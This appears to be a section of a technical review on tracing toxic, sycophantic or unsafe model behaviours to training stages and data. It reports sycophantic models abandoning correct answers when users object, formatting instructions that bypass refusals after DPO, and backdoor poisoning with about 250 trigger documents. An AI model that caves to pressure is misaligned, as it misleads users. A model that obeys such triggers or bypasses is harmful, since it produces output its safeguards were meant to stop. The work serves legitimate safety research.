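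A model probably learns most of its insults from web pages, but whether it writes one when a user asks depends largely on post-training. Suppose a model complies with 90% of requests for insults before post-training, 10% after SFT, and 40% after DPO. The data or settings of the DPO stage must have caused the rise from 10% to 40%. DPO undid some of the restraint that SFT had taught, rather than teaching the model insults, which the base model could already write.

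### Harmful prompts at 39 checkpoints

In a project for the research programme MARS, Maruyama and Pace followed Olmo 3 7B through 39 checkpoints: 28 from pretraining, five from mid-training, two from the long-document stage, and the four base, SFT, DPO and final Instruct models. They studied the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

At each checkpoint, they averaged the activations for 1,000 harmful prompts in a category such as violence or hate speech, then did the same for harmless prompts. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and harmful prompts should lie further along it than harmless ones. The directions were similar within each of three periods: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining up to the base model, and post-training. The directions changed particularly sharply between the base model and SFT.

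Most of this change was probably a general reorganization of the activations, since all seven categories shifted in nearly the same way at the same checkpoints and the average for harmless prompts moved with them. The change therefore doesn't show that SFT gave the model a new concept of harm. The gaps between pretraining checkpoints also ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 training steps, which can make a gradual change look sudden.

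The directions also ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one at least about 90% of the time, even at the start of training, when the model's parameters were still random. A random model can't recognize harm, so the separation must have come from particular words in the prompts. When a language model reworded the test prompts, the figure at early checkpoints fell to between 60% and 80%.

Maruyama and Pace also steered the final Instruct model with directions from six checkpoints. The earliest directions produced gibberish or had no reliable effect. Those from about step 100,000 onwards had a modest effect, and those from post-training had a strong one. The later directions have an advantage in this comparison because they come from models whose activations resemble the Instruct model's.

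Without steering, the model refused 32% of the time. Steering it towards "harmful" made it refuse more often, in some cases almost always. The direction therefore seems to represent the harmfulness of the request rather than of the answer, so the study is better evidence of when Olmo 3 learned to recognize harmful requests than of when it became willing to fulfil them.

### Olmo 3's values after each stage

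A project in MATS, another research programme for AI safety, measured what Olmo 3 7B wrote at five points in training: as a base model, after SFT for Think, after SFT for Instruct (which starts from the Think model), after DPO and after reinforcement learning. Each of the 43,960 questions forced a choice between two of 265 values, such as trauma responsiveness and goal orientation. A language model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, and the value with the higher score won.

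The researchers turned these wins into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which is similar to the rating system in chess. It gives each value $i$ a score $s_i$ so that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

A value that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of their contests.

Safety-related values ranked low in the base model, as expected of a model that only continues text. SFT raised their rank, and DPO lowered it again. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking least, perhaps because Olmo 3's tasks at that stage reward only answers that a computer can check.

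Much of what changed may have been the model's tendency to refuse rather than its values. For many of the safety-related values, refusing counted as the strongest support for the value, so a model that refused less would score lower on all of them at once. The researchers wrote a second set of questions that didn't call for refusals. On these, the changes tracked refusal less closely, though the safety-related values still tended to move together.

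DPO can make a model less safe even when every pair favours the safer answer. The researchers showed this by training the SFT model on a public dataset in which people had chosen the less harmful of two answers. They think the model became less safe because even the preferred answers were more harmful than what it would have written itself.

The pattern may not hold for other developers. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only SFT after pretraining. Their scores were very similar on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on programming tasks, so Gemini's later training stages seem to have changed these behaviours little. Google DeepMind doesn't extend this claim to other models.

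### How DPO weakened OLMo 2's refusals

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces one such change to individual preference pairs. OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests after SFT but complied with them after DPO if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. For example, when asked to write something dishonest about a business competitor, the DPO model never complied without a word limit but complied 95% of the time with one. The SFT model refused both versions. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

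Goodfire's method compares two changes: the change in the model's answers, and the difference between the two answers in each training pair.

1. Grok 4 wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and the researchers added formatting instructions to them. They kept the 150 requests for which only the DPO model, and only with the formatting instruction, gave a harmful answer.
2. For each request, they ran the SFT model's refusal and the DPO model's harmful answer through the SFT model. They averaged the activations over each answer and subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful answer's.
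3. They averaged the 150 results into one vector, $b$, which represents the change in behaviour.
4. They ran both answers in every DPO pair through the same SFT model. Subtracting the rejected answer's average from the preferred answer's gave a vector $d_j$ for each pair $j$.
5. They ranked the roughly 378,000 pairs by the cosine similarity between $b$ and $d_j$, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of length.

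With $a(\cdot)$ for the average activations over an answer, the two vectors are

$$b = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{k=1}^{150}\left[a(y_k^{\text{DPO}}) - a(y_k^{\text{SFT}})\right], \qquad d_j = a(y_j^{\text{preferred}}) - a(y_j^{\text{rejected}}).$$

Subtracting one answer's vector from the other's removes much of what the two answers share, such as their topic. This matters because attribution methods often fail to distinguish a refusal from the request it refuses, as happened in Jiao and colleagues' tests. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers reverses the resulting vector, so a pair scores high if the preferred answer complies and the rejected one refuses, and low if the labels are swapped. The preferred answer complied with a crude or sexual request in all five of the highest-ranked pairs and refused in all five of the lowest.

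As a check, the researchers added $b$ to the SFT model's activations. The model then complied with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction but still refused almost all of those without one, as the DPO model did.

They then repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint on edited data. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, cut harmful answers by 63% on 120 requests from real chatbot users. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs cut harmful answers by 78%. Removing pairs made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often but didn't noticeably affect mathematics or instruction following. Swapping labels also lowered its mathematics score a little.

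Many of these labels were probably mistakes. Ai2 had collected answers from a pool of 20 language models, had GPT-4o grade them, and used the highest-graded answer as the preferred one. An answer that follows a detailed instruction can easily get a better grade than a refusal, even when refusing is right.

The largest reduction, 84%, came from dropping every pair with an answer from any of four source models. This result is harder to interpret because Goodfire tried four ways of choosing the models, each of which picked a different set, and 84% was the best result. Dropping these pairs also removes far more data. If Ai2 had used all 20 models equally, about 37% of the pairs would contain an answer from at least one of the four.

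Goodfire also compared its ranking with one from the gradient method LESS and one from GPT-5-mini's judgments of how toxic each answer was. The activation method did best when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two did better when they removed the fewest. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with activations, $320 with LESS and $500 with GPT-5-mini. The $30 doesn't include building the vector, which took 100 answers per request from each model, with and without the formatting instruction.

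The retraining results are good evidence that the highest-ranked pairs caused much of the change. They don't explain why the model learned from those pairs when others in the same dataset rewarded refusal. Any ranking puts some pairs at the top, so finding pairs that encourage a behaviour doesn't show that the dataset as a whole encourages it.

### Predicting what a preference dataset teaches

A larger Goodfire team tried to predict the effect of a whole dataset before training on it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied 259,842 preference pairs from Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3. They did most of the detailed work with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which they first trained on Dolci using supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

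Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into features. It has about 65,000 features, few of which are active at once, and many correspond to a recognizable concept. The team grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters, each representing a broader concept such as refusal or Christian scripture. They also sorted the pairs into 512 groups by the concepts that appeared in either answer, ignoring which answer was preferred because sorting by preference would have built the result into the groups.

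For a pair of answers and a concept with feature set $R$, the team calculated

$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{g \in R}\left(c_g - r_g\right),$$

where $c_g$ is 1 if feature $g$ is active on more than 1% of the preferred answer's tokens and 0 otherwise, and $r_g$ is the same for the rejected answer. Suppose the refusal concept has four features. If none of them is active in the preferred answer and three are active in the rejected one, then $u = -0.75$, so the pair discourages refusal. The team compared the average of $u$ in each group of pairs with the average elsewhere. If the average is −0.5 in a group of crime stories and −0.1 in the rest of the data, the crime stories discourage refusal unusually strongly.

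Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model with DPO and measured how often each concept appeared in its answers. Across the whole dataset, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much each concept's frequency changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). For changes specific to one kind of prompt, they explained 58%. Some kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data, so training on them had little measurable effect.

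The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so these figures don't show how well the method would predict answers to unfamiliar prompts. A high $R^2$ over hundreds of concepts could also come mostly from style, such as longer answers and more formatting, so the method could still miss a rare harm.

The method did find one serious problem. In many Dolci pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request, often one that the user had presented as fiction or a hypothetical question. After DPO, both sizes of Llama 3.1 that the team tested (8B and 70B) complied with more harmful requests than before, and so did Olmo 3 7B and the 32B version of Olmo 3.1. However, Goodfire's summary of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, notes that the larger Llama model was trained on Ai2's older Tülu 3 data. The models also refused fewer harmless requests after DPO, which was a benefit.

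The published data made it possible to find the individual pairs. Ai2 (2026) reports that Goodfire traced part of the regression to them. Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, told Ai2 that the team could change one component of training and compare the result with the official Olmo checkpoints.

### Fixing the safety regression

The team tried several fixes, and reward shaping worked most consistently. In ordinary DPO, the loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. The margin $m$ measures how much more training has raised the probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The strength of the push towards the preferred answer is $1 - \sigma(m)$, which is 0.5 at the start, when $m = 0$. Reward shaping replaces $m$ with

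$$m + \lambda\left(s_{\text{preferred}} - s_{\text{rejected}}\right),$$

where $s$ scores each answer for an unwanted concept, here compliance with harmful requests, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction.

When the preferred answer complies and the rejected one refuses, an added term of 2 reduces the push towards compliance from 0.5 to 0.12, because compliance already accounts for most of the preference. When the labels are reversed, the term is −2 and the push towards refusal rises from 0.5 to 0.88. Removing bad pairs from the data can only eliminate the push towards compliance, while reward shaping can also strengthen the push towards refusal and so leave a model safer than it was before DPO.

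Across the four models, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It also kept much of the general improvement from DPO. A larger $\lambda$ made the models refuse more harmful requests, but too large a value can lower their general ability.

The method also found problems that few people would think to test for. After DPO on Dolci, the Llama model praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics, invented web links when asked about sensitive topics, and more often recognized which benchmark a question came from. It was also more likely to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Bhalla and colleagues' fixes reduced all four behaviours on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

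Goodfire also ran a test with a known answer, rewriting 5% of the training examples to mention goblins. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions, and the fixes greatly reduced this. The planted mentions of goblins are much easier to separate from the rest of the data than flattery about physics. Goodfire sells these tools as part of Silico, its platform for model developers, so independent tests on other datasets would be valuable.

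### When removing the data changes nothing

Rosser and Lee (2026), also working in MATS, tried the same general approach on the assistant-like habits that Olmo 3 acquires in SFT, but it mostly didn't work.

They couldn't afford to repeat the full SFT stage many times, so they made a smaller version. They took the 7-billion-parameter model after mid-training and trained a small set of added parameters on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the SFT data for Olmo 3 Think. They then chose seven behaviours that were more common after SFT:

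- using bold text and similar formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

For each behaviour, they ranked the training examples with several methods, including EK-FAC, a variant of Goodfire's activation method, a probe and an LLM judge (Gemini 3 Flash). They then retrained the model without the top 10% or 25% of examples and compared it with a model trained after removing the same number of random examples. Targeted removal did no better than random removal for most behaviours, but it clearly did better for refusal.

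The result for "your feelings are valid" is especially surprising. Only about 50 examples (roughly 0.2%) contained that kind of phrase. The researchers removed 2,500 examples, yet the model used the phrase as often as before. They don't report how many of the 50 were among those removed. Deleting all 50 with a word search would have been a cleaner test.

A similar test for bold text deleted every bold marker from the training data, but the retrained model used bold just as often. This result is less certain than the others, because a reader who tried a quick replication reported that removing bold from the right documents did reduce the model's use of bold.

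### A planted control

To check whether the ranking methods were bad at finding the responsible examples, Rosser and Lee tested them on emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice about one narrow subject makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. They trained a model on a mix of 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

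| Method of removal | Bad-advice examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known source | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge found nearly all the bad advice, and removing it eliminated the misaligned answers. EK-FAC found slightly more of the bad advice than the activation method did but reduced misalignment much less. Evidently, either some bad examples contributed more to the misalignment than others, or the harmless examples that each method removed also affected the results.

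This control shows that the methods can work, but it was an easy test because half of the data was harmful and all the harmful examples concerned one subject. The SFT examples that encourage a liberal lean are less distinct from the rest of the data.

The model from the smaller SFT run gave a usable assistant-style answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for Ai2's own SFT model. Anything that disrupts such a weak model can look like a successful filter. For example, the probe seemed to remove references to ethical frameworks, but the model retrained after filtering with the probe had barely become an assistant and scored low on every other behaviour too.

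### Spread through the data or learned earlier

Rosser and Lee offer two possible explanations. SFT may teach these behaviours through faint signals in nearly every example, so no small set of examples is responsible. Alternatively, the model may have learned the behaviours before SFT as parts of a persona, a consistent character it can adopt. SFT would then only make it adopt the assistant persona more reliably, and almost any assistant-style data would have this effect.

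When the researchers trained the mid-trained model on coding problems alone, every behaviour except refusal became more common, though bold text and comments that feelings are valid increased less than they did with the full data. Coding solutions have no obvious connection with liberal opinions, but they could carry a faint trace of the views of the model that wrote them, or bring out an assistant persona that already had those views.

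Other evidence favours the persona explanation. Some of the chat-style instructions in Olmo 3's mid-training data came from the Tülu 3 collection, which Ai2 later reused in the SFT data. When the researchers started the mid-trained model's answers with "Okay," a common opening for its reasoning, the model behaved more like the SFT model, and matched it on some behaviours.

They also took answers from Ai2's SFT model, cut them off just before the behaviour appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue them. That model usually showed the same behaviour, except for refusals and comments about valid feelings. This test may overstate what the mid-trained model had learned, because a model often continues in the style of the text it is given.

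If mid-training had created the persona, the behaviours should be easier to filter in a model that skipped that stage. Rosser and Lee tested this on a checkpoint from the end of pretraining. It needed four times as much SFT to become a coherent assistant, and training it on a narrow subject brought out the behaviours less fully. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for comments about valid feelings, but still less well than the researchers expected. Mid-training therefore can't be the whole explanation. Pretraining may also have contributed, since some web pages in Dolma 3 probably contain chatbot answers.

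Comments about valid feelings fit the idea of a spread-out signal better. The mid-trained model didn't readily produce them, so SFT seems to have taught them, yet removing the highest-ranked examples made no difference. The MATS study of values offers some indirect support too. It tried to predict changes in values from the training data, and a 1% sample gave similar predictions to the whole dataset, as one would expect if the signal were nearly everywhere. Both explanations could be right, for different behaviours.

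Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that filtering SFT data often works surprisingly poorly for Gemini too, and considers seven possible reasons. The traits it examines include expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test.

### Why both results can hold

Goodfire succeeded and Rosser and Lee mostly failed, but their results agree on refusal, the one behaviour both studied. Goodfire traced a loss of refusals, and refusal was the behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter. Rosser and Lee also confirmed this in reverse, since their model didn't refuse more often when trained only on coding problems but did when they added back the examples ranked highest for refusal.

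The training stages also differ in what each example contains. A DPO pair has two answers to the same prompt, and if one complies and the other refuses, that is mostly what separates them. An SFT example is a single answer that demonstrates a tone, a layout and a set of opinions at once. Removing the SFT examples with the strongest liberal lean leaves thousands of others written in the same assistant's voice.

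OLMo 2 refused the requests in Goodfire's test after SFT but complied after DPO, so the cause had to be in the DPO stage. Most of the behaviours Rosser and Lee studied, by contrast, seem to have been available to the model before SFT, and editing the SFT data could not remove what the model had already learned.

Bhalla and colleagues encountered this limit. They removed the pond stories from the DPO data, but training on the remaining data still made the model somewhat more likely to write them. When they searched the SFT data, they found a much larger cluster of similar stories. DPO had probably strengthened a tendency the model had learned during SFT, perhaps because other fan fiction remained in the preference data.

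This suggests searching different training stages first for toxic and biased outputs. If a model writes insults on request but its previous checkpoint refused, the preference pairs are a promising place to look. A model that keeps describing librarians as shy is more likely to have learned the stereotype earlier, from many documents. Before ranking training examples, a researcher can give the previous checkpoint the opening of the harmful answer and see how it continues. The researcher should also try the openings of harmless answers, because a base model may produce stereotypes after any opening.

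## What tracing misses in very large corpora

Better formulas may fix some errors in attribution scores, but other problems would remain even if a researcher could measure any document's effect perfectly. The document responsible for an output may not be in the sample, or the effect may be spread across a thousand documents. Training text may also give the model a leaning that isn't explicit in the text. For some models, outsiders can't search the corpus at all.

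### A few hundred documents among billions

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a huge corpus dilutes a handful of bad documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a model to write gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. The larger models also trained on more clean text, up to 260 billion tokens.

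The models behaved normally with 100 planted documents, but with 250, the trigger worked at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the number of planted documents mattered far more than their share of the corpus. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

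The finding doesn't mean that any 250 pages can make a model hateful. A trigger phrase probably works so well because nothing else in the corpus contains it, so the model never learns from clean text to respond differently. If 250 pages called librarians shy, they would compete with everything else the model reads about librarians. The finding is more worrying for subjects that few pages mention, such as a small ethnic group or a private person. The effect also weakened when the team continued training on clean text. Their largest corpus was less than a twentieth the size of Dolma 3 Mix.

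But it does show that a cause can be too small for a sample to catch. The 5.68 million documents that Matlin and colleagues scored are about 0.45% of the distinct documents in Dolma 3 Mix. A uniform sample of that size would contain, on average,

$$250 \times 0.0045 \approx 1.1$$

of the 250 planted documents, and the chance that it contained none would be

$$(1 - 0.0045)^{250} \approx 0.32.$$

About a third of the time, the sample would contain no planted documents. A 95% chance of including at least one would require sampling 1.2% of the corpus. That sample would still hold only about three planted documents, too few to notice in an average over thousands.

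The team took up to 10,000 documents from each combination of topic and format, so the actual sample wasn't uniform. It could include all 250 documents if they fell into a combination with fewer than 10,000 documents, but it would miss all of them 88% of the time if they fell into one with 20 million.

The best remedy is to search the whole corpus instead of sampling it. An infini-gram index can find a distinctive phrase in milliseconds, however rare it is. A researcher can also use word matching to pick candidates from the full corpus, then compute gradients only for those. But both approaches need some words to search for. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, the gibberish was random, so only a search for the trigger would have led to the planted documents. Someone investigating a strange output may not know which part of the prompt triggered it.

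### When a thousand pages share the blame

A stereotype can also be hard to trace because too many documents express it. Suppose the corpus contains $n$ near-copies of a page that calls librarians shy, and the share of the model's descriptions of librarians that mention shyness is $n/(n+10)$. The first few copies raise that share a lot, but each additional copy raises it by less than the one before.

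| Copies removed | Copies left | Descriptions that mention shyness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 99.010% |
| 1 | 999 | 99.009% |
| 900 | 100 | 90.9% |
| 990 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

Removing any one of the thousand copies lowers the share of outputs that mention shyness by about 0.001 percentage points, so a perfectly accurate score for each copy would be close to zero. The thousand scores would add up to about one point, although removing all the copies lowers the share by 99 points. A filter that caught 90% of the copies would also seem to fail, because the model would still mention shyness 91% of the time.

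Retraining couldn't detect the effect of a single copy either. If results vary between runs by a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, bringing the standard error down to the size of the effect would take about 19 million runs on each version of the corpus. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) points out that one missing example among billions is unlikely to change a model measurably. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) did detect the effects of single examples, but it did so by averaging a very large number of runs of a small network trained on data about concrete.

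Deduplication reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that near-copies, reworded templates and pages that repeat the same information remain even after aggressive deduplication. To measure how much near-copies contribute to memorization, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, inserted made-up 100-token passages into books, with ten versions of each passage, and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. They then used the model's loss to separate these passages from similar unseen ones, and measured the results by AUC. This is the chance that the test ranks a training passage as more likely to have been seen than an unseen one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

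| Versions of each passage in the training text | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Original and nine versions with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Original and nine versions with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

The model learned a passage almost as well from near-copies as from exact ones. Near-copies are also common in real corpora. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the sequences that occur more than once in the Pile also had a version with at most four tokens changed. An exact-match count of an insult can therefore understate how often the model was trained on it or a near-copy.

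Even documents with few words in common can act as copies of each other for a strong model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of 1,000 web texts with those of altered versions, including translations into Chinese, French and German. In weak models, gradients mostly reflected surface features such as the language, but as models got stronger, a text and its translation pushed the parameters in increasingly similar directions.

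Kazdan and colleagues also derived a formula for how much independent information such documents provide. If $\rho$ is the part of the gradient's variation that comes from meaning rather than wording, then $n$ documents with the same meaning are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + \rho(n-1)}$$

independent ones. For a thousand documents, that is about ten when $\rho = 0.1$ and two when $\rho = 0.5$. The formula simplifies a lot, but it implies that the problem of shared causes grows as models improve. It probably also grows with the corpus. When the team compared 192 million educational web pages by meaning, close neighbours became common much faster than expected once a sample exceeded about ten million pages. In a corpus written entirely by language models, this happened at about a tenth of the size. More than half of Olmo 3's mid-training text is synthetic, so it may contain many such neighbours.

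The obvious remedy is to score groups of documents. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction to the usual sum of single scores. If $u_S$ is the sum of $H^{-1}\nabla \ell_j$ over the documents in group $S$, $N$ is the number of training documents and $H_L$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the output, their estimate of the effect of removing the group is

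$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla L^{\top} u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\, u_S^{\top} H_L\, u_S.$$

The first term is the usual sum. The second depends on every pair of documents in the group and grows quickly when all of them shift the parameters in the same direction. On six combinations of datasets and small models, none of which were language models, the corrected estimate matched the results of retraining much better than the plain sum did.

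A correction of this kind still relies on what happens near the trained model's parameters. In the librarian example, a full second-order estimate would raise the predicted fall from one percentage point to about two, but the real fall is 99. The researcher must also know which documents belong together before scoring them. In strong models, documents that teach the same thing have similar gradients, so a program could group them. The researcher would then have to remove the whole group and retrain a model to find out whether it mattered.

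### Leanings that the text never states

Some behaviours seem to have no source text to group. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) reports that language models usually answer Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to choose one to recommend. Across 102 models, the most commonly recommended brand differed from the most commonly named one in 26 of 42 kinds of product.

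Parikh looked for the origin of these picks in models with public checkpoints. At each training stage, Parikh gave the model a list of three brands and compared the probability of the usual pick with that of the brand models usually name. For Olmo 3 7B, the pick's share of the two brands' combined probability was 52% after SFT and rose by 24 percentage points after DPO. For Olmo 3.1 32B, it rose by 16 points. Parikh searched 260,000 preference pairs for requests for advice on these products and found only three preferred answers and one rejected answer that named the picked brand.

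The timing is less clear than those probabilities suggest. When Parikh had Olmo 3 7B write out its choices from lists, it chose the usual pick 34% of the time after SFT, 36% after DPO and 42% after reinforcement learning. The base models already leaned towards the usual picks in sentences phrased as advice, so DPO seems to have strengthened an existing association rather than created one.

Parikh suspects that the preference came from the models that wrote or graded the answers, whose training text is often secret. Lambert explained on Interconnects that Olmo 3's post-training drew on both open and closed models. Many of Olmo 3's DPO pairs set an answer from Qwen3 32B against one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The evidence is mixed. In Ai2's older Tülu 3 pipeline, where GPT-4o graded the answers, DPO moved picks towards the brands GPT-4o favours by 8 percentage points. A similar test with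 Qwen3 32B and Olmo 3 found no clear effect.

A leaning can pass through unrelated text because it slightly changes many small choices. Suppose it makes a teacher model write "certainly" rather than "perhaps" in 51% of answers instead of 50%. Over 125,000 answers, this adds 1,250 uses of "certainly", about seven times the standard deviation expected from chance (177). Training combines the effects of all the answers, so a student model can learn from a pattern that no reader could detect in a single answer. If the student already associates that pattern with the teacher's leaning, it may take on the leaning as well.

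*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a more harmful example in Olmo 3. The researchers asked factual questions that the model answered correctly, had the user object with a reply such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Switched to a wrong answer |
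|---|---|
| After SFT | 12% |
| After Ai2's DPO | 32% |
| After DPO on only the Qwen3 pairs | 35% |
| After DPO on the same pairs with the labels swapped | 0.6% |

The preference data contained no example of a model giving in like this. Only 11 of the 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was usually asking for an update to something the earlier answer had missed. Agreement with the user's opinion was also about equally rare in preferred and rejected answers, at around 6%. But Qwen3 32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B on the same test. When one model $C$ writes every preferred answer and another model $R$ writes every rejected one, the labels reward an answer $y$ in proportion to

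$$\log \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)},$$

so DPO pushes the student towards whatever is more typical of $C$ than of $R$, including habits that don't show in the text.

Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models with other pairs of teachers. The ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. This isn't conclusive, because larger models tended to give in more often, so the ratio could partly reflect some other difference between large and small teachers. The swapped labels do show that the pairs caused the change, regardless of what the students learned from them.

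Blank and colleagues used Goodfire's activation method to remove the 60,000 pairs most associated with giving in, but the model gave in about as often as before. A random set of about 75,000 pairs was enough to produce the full effect. This resembles what Rosser and Lee found when they filtered SFT data, and it suggests that researchers may find the cause more easily by changing which model wrote the answers than by ranking the answers. Using a varied pool of teachers chosen by a GPT model, as Ai2 did for the other half of its main preference data, produced less than half the increase in giving in.

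### How far subliminal learning goes

Cloud and colleagues had already produced an extreme version of this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and removed anything that wasn't a properly formatted number. When they fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on the numbers, it named cats as its favourite animal more often.

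*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that the effect extends beyond numbers to ordinary text, with some preferences passing through faithful paraphrases even after filtering for content. Two of five animal preferences transferred strongly, two weakly and one not at all. The researchers couldn't fully rule out subtle differences in meaning between the paraphrases, and they didn't test harmful traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied 30 traits and found that related ones tend to transfer together.

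Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that subliminal learning is a reliable way for traits to spread. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the rest unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with a moderate number of added parameters and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one setting, a model trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13% without it. The rate before training was 9%.

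Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, offer a partial reply. They argue that the trait is in the data even when the student fails to learn it. Suppose a teacher with system prompt $s^*$ wrote the dataset. If the same model, with some other prompt $s$, has to predict that text, its average loss is

$$\text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big),$$

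where $x$ is a request and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two probability distributions. The difference is zero when $s$ is the teacher's own prompt, so in principle a search for the prompt with the lowest loss would reveal the instruction behind the numbers.

Their method, SALVE, searches approximately for such a prompt. It first trains a set of vectors to replace a system prompt, then has the model describe those vectors in words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. On number sequences from teachers trained to prefer a particular animal, 18 of 20 runs produced a prompt that named the right animal. SALVE also worked on data that had barely changed the student. When Hu and colleagues trained only the part of the student that turns tokens into vectors, students that had not picked up the preference under the usual training did so. How a model is trained therefore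 affects whether it picks up a hidden preference, and a failed transfer doesn't show that the data is free of one.

SALVE may be more useful for tracing than another ranking method because it examines a dataset as a whole. Hu and colleagues tested it on real preference data. From 740,000 existing pairs, they selected the 25,000 that best matched an instruction to flatter the user. The pairs didn't have to mention flattery. All five models trained on the selection became more sycophantic, including Olmo 3 7B. For Olmo 3 7B, one run of SALVE recovered a prompt that contained a promise to give only compliments, followed by an off-topic warning about carbohydrates. On randomly chosen pairs, SALVE almost always produced a generic prompt.

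The result describes what a model learns from a dataset but doesn't identify the documents responsible. SALVE was also much less reliable when the team set the teacher's preference by altering its activations instead of its prompt. A real teacher's leanings come from its own training, and a short instruction may not fully describe them.

### From Olmo to closed models

Most tracing studies use models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Whether their findings apply to the leading closed models depends partly on whether the same data affects small and large models in the same way.

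In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of several sizes on ten datasets. The datasets usually ranked in much the same order for a model with 57 million parameters as for one with 760 million, even though the smaller model took 175 times less compute to train. The rankings were similar even on some tests where the small model did no better than guessing. The smallest model, with 40 million parameters, was a poor predictor of larger models' results on two question-answering tests. The study measured loss on ordinary text and benchmarks, not harmful outputs, and its largest model was very small by current standards.

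A researcher might also calculate attribution scores on a small proxy model and apply them to the larger one. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) trained proxies on the same data as a target model. It then measured how well the proxies' scores predicted the target's behaviour after retraining on random subsets of that data, using a rank correlation in which 1 would be a perfect prediction.

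| Target | Proxy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2, two-thirds the size | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | A GPT-2 model 3% of the size | 0.10 |
| ResNet-9, an image classifier | ResNet-9 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18, a less similar design | 0.10 |

A smaller proxy of the same design did nearly as well as the target, but one with a different design did badly. Training the proxy to imitate the target's outputs barely helped. Even the best correlation for GPT-2 was low, so the proxies nearly matched a weak result.

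The bigger obstacle is that Zhang and colleagues assume the researcher has the target model's training data. Someone could train a proxy on Dolma 3 to study an insult from a closed model, but the scores would show only which Dolma 3 pages a model can learn such insults from. The researcher still wouldn't know which pages the closed model learned from, or even whether it had trained on the Dolma 3 pages.

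### Guessing what a model trained on

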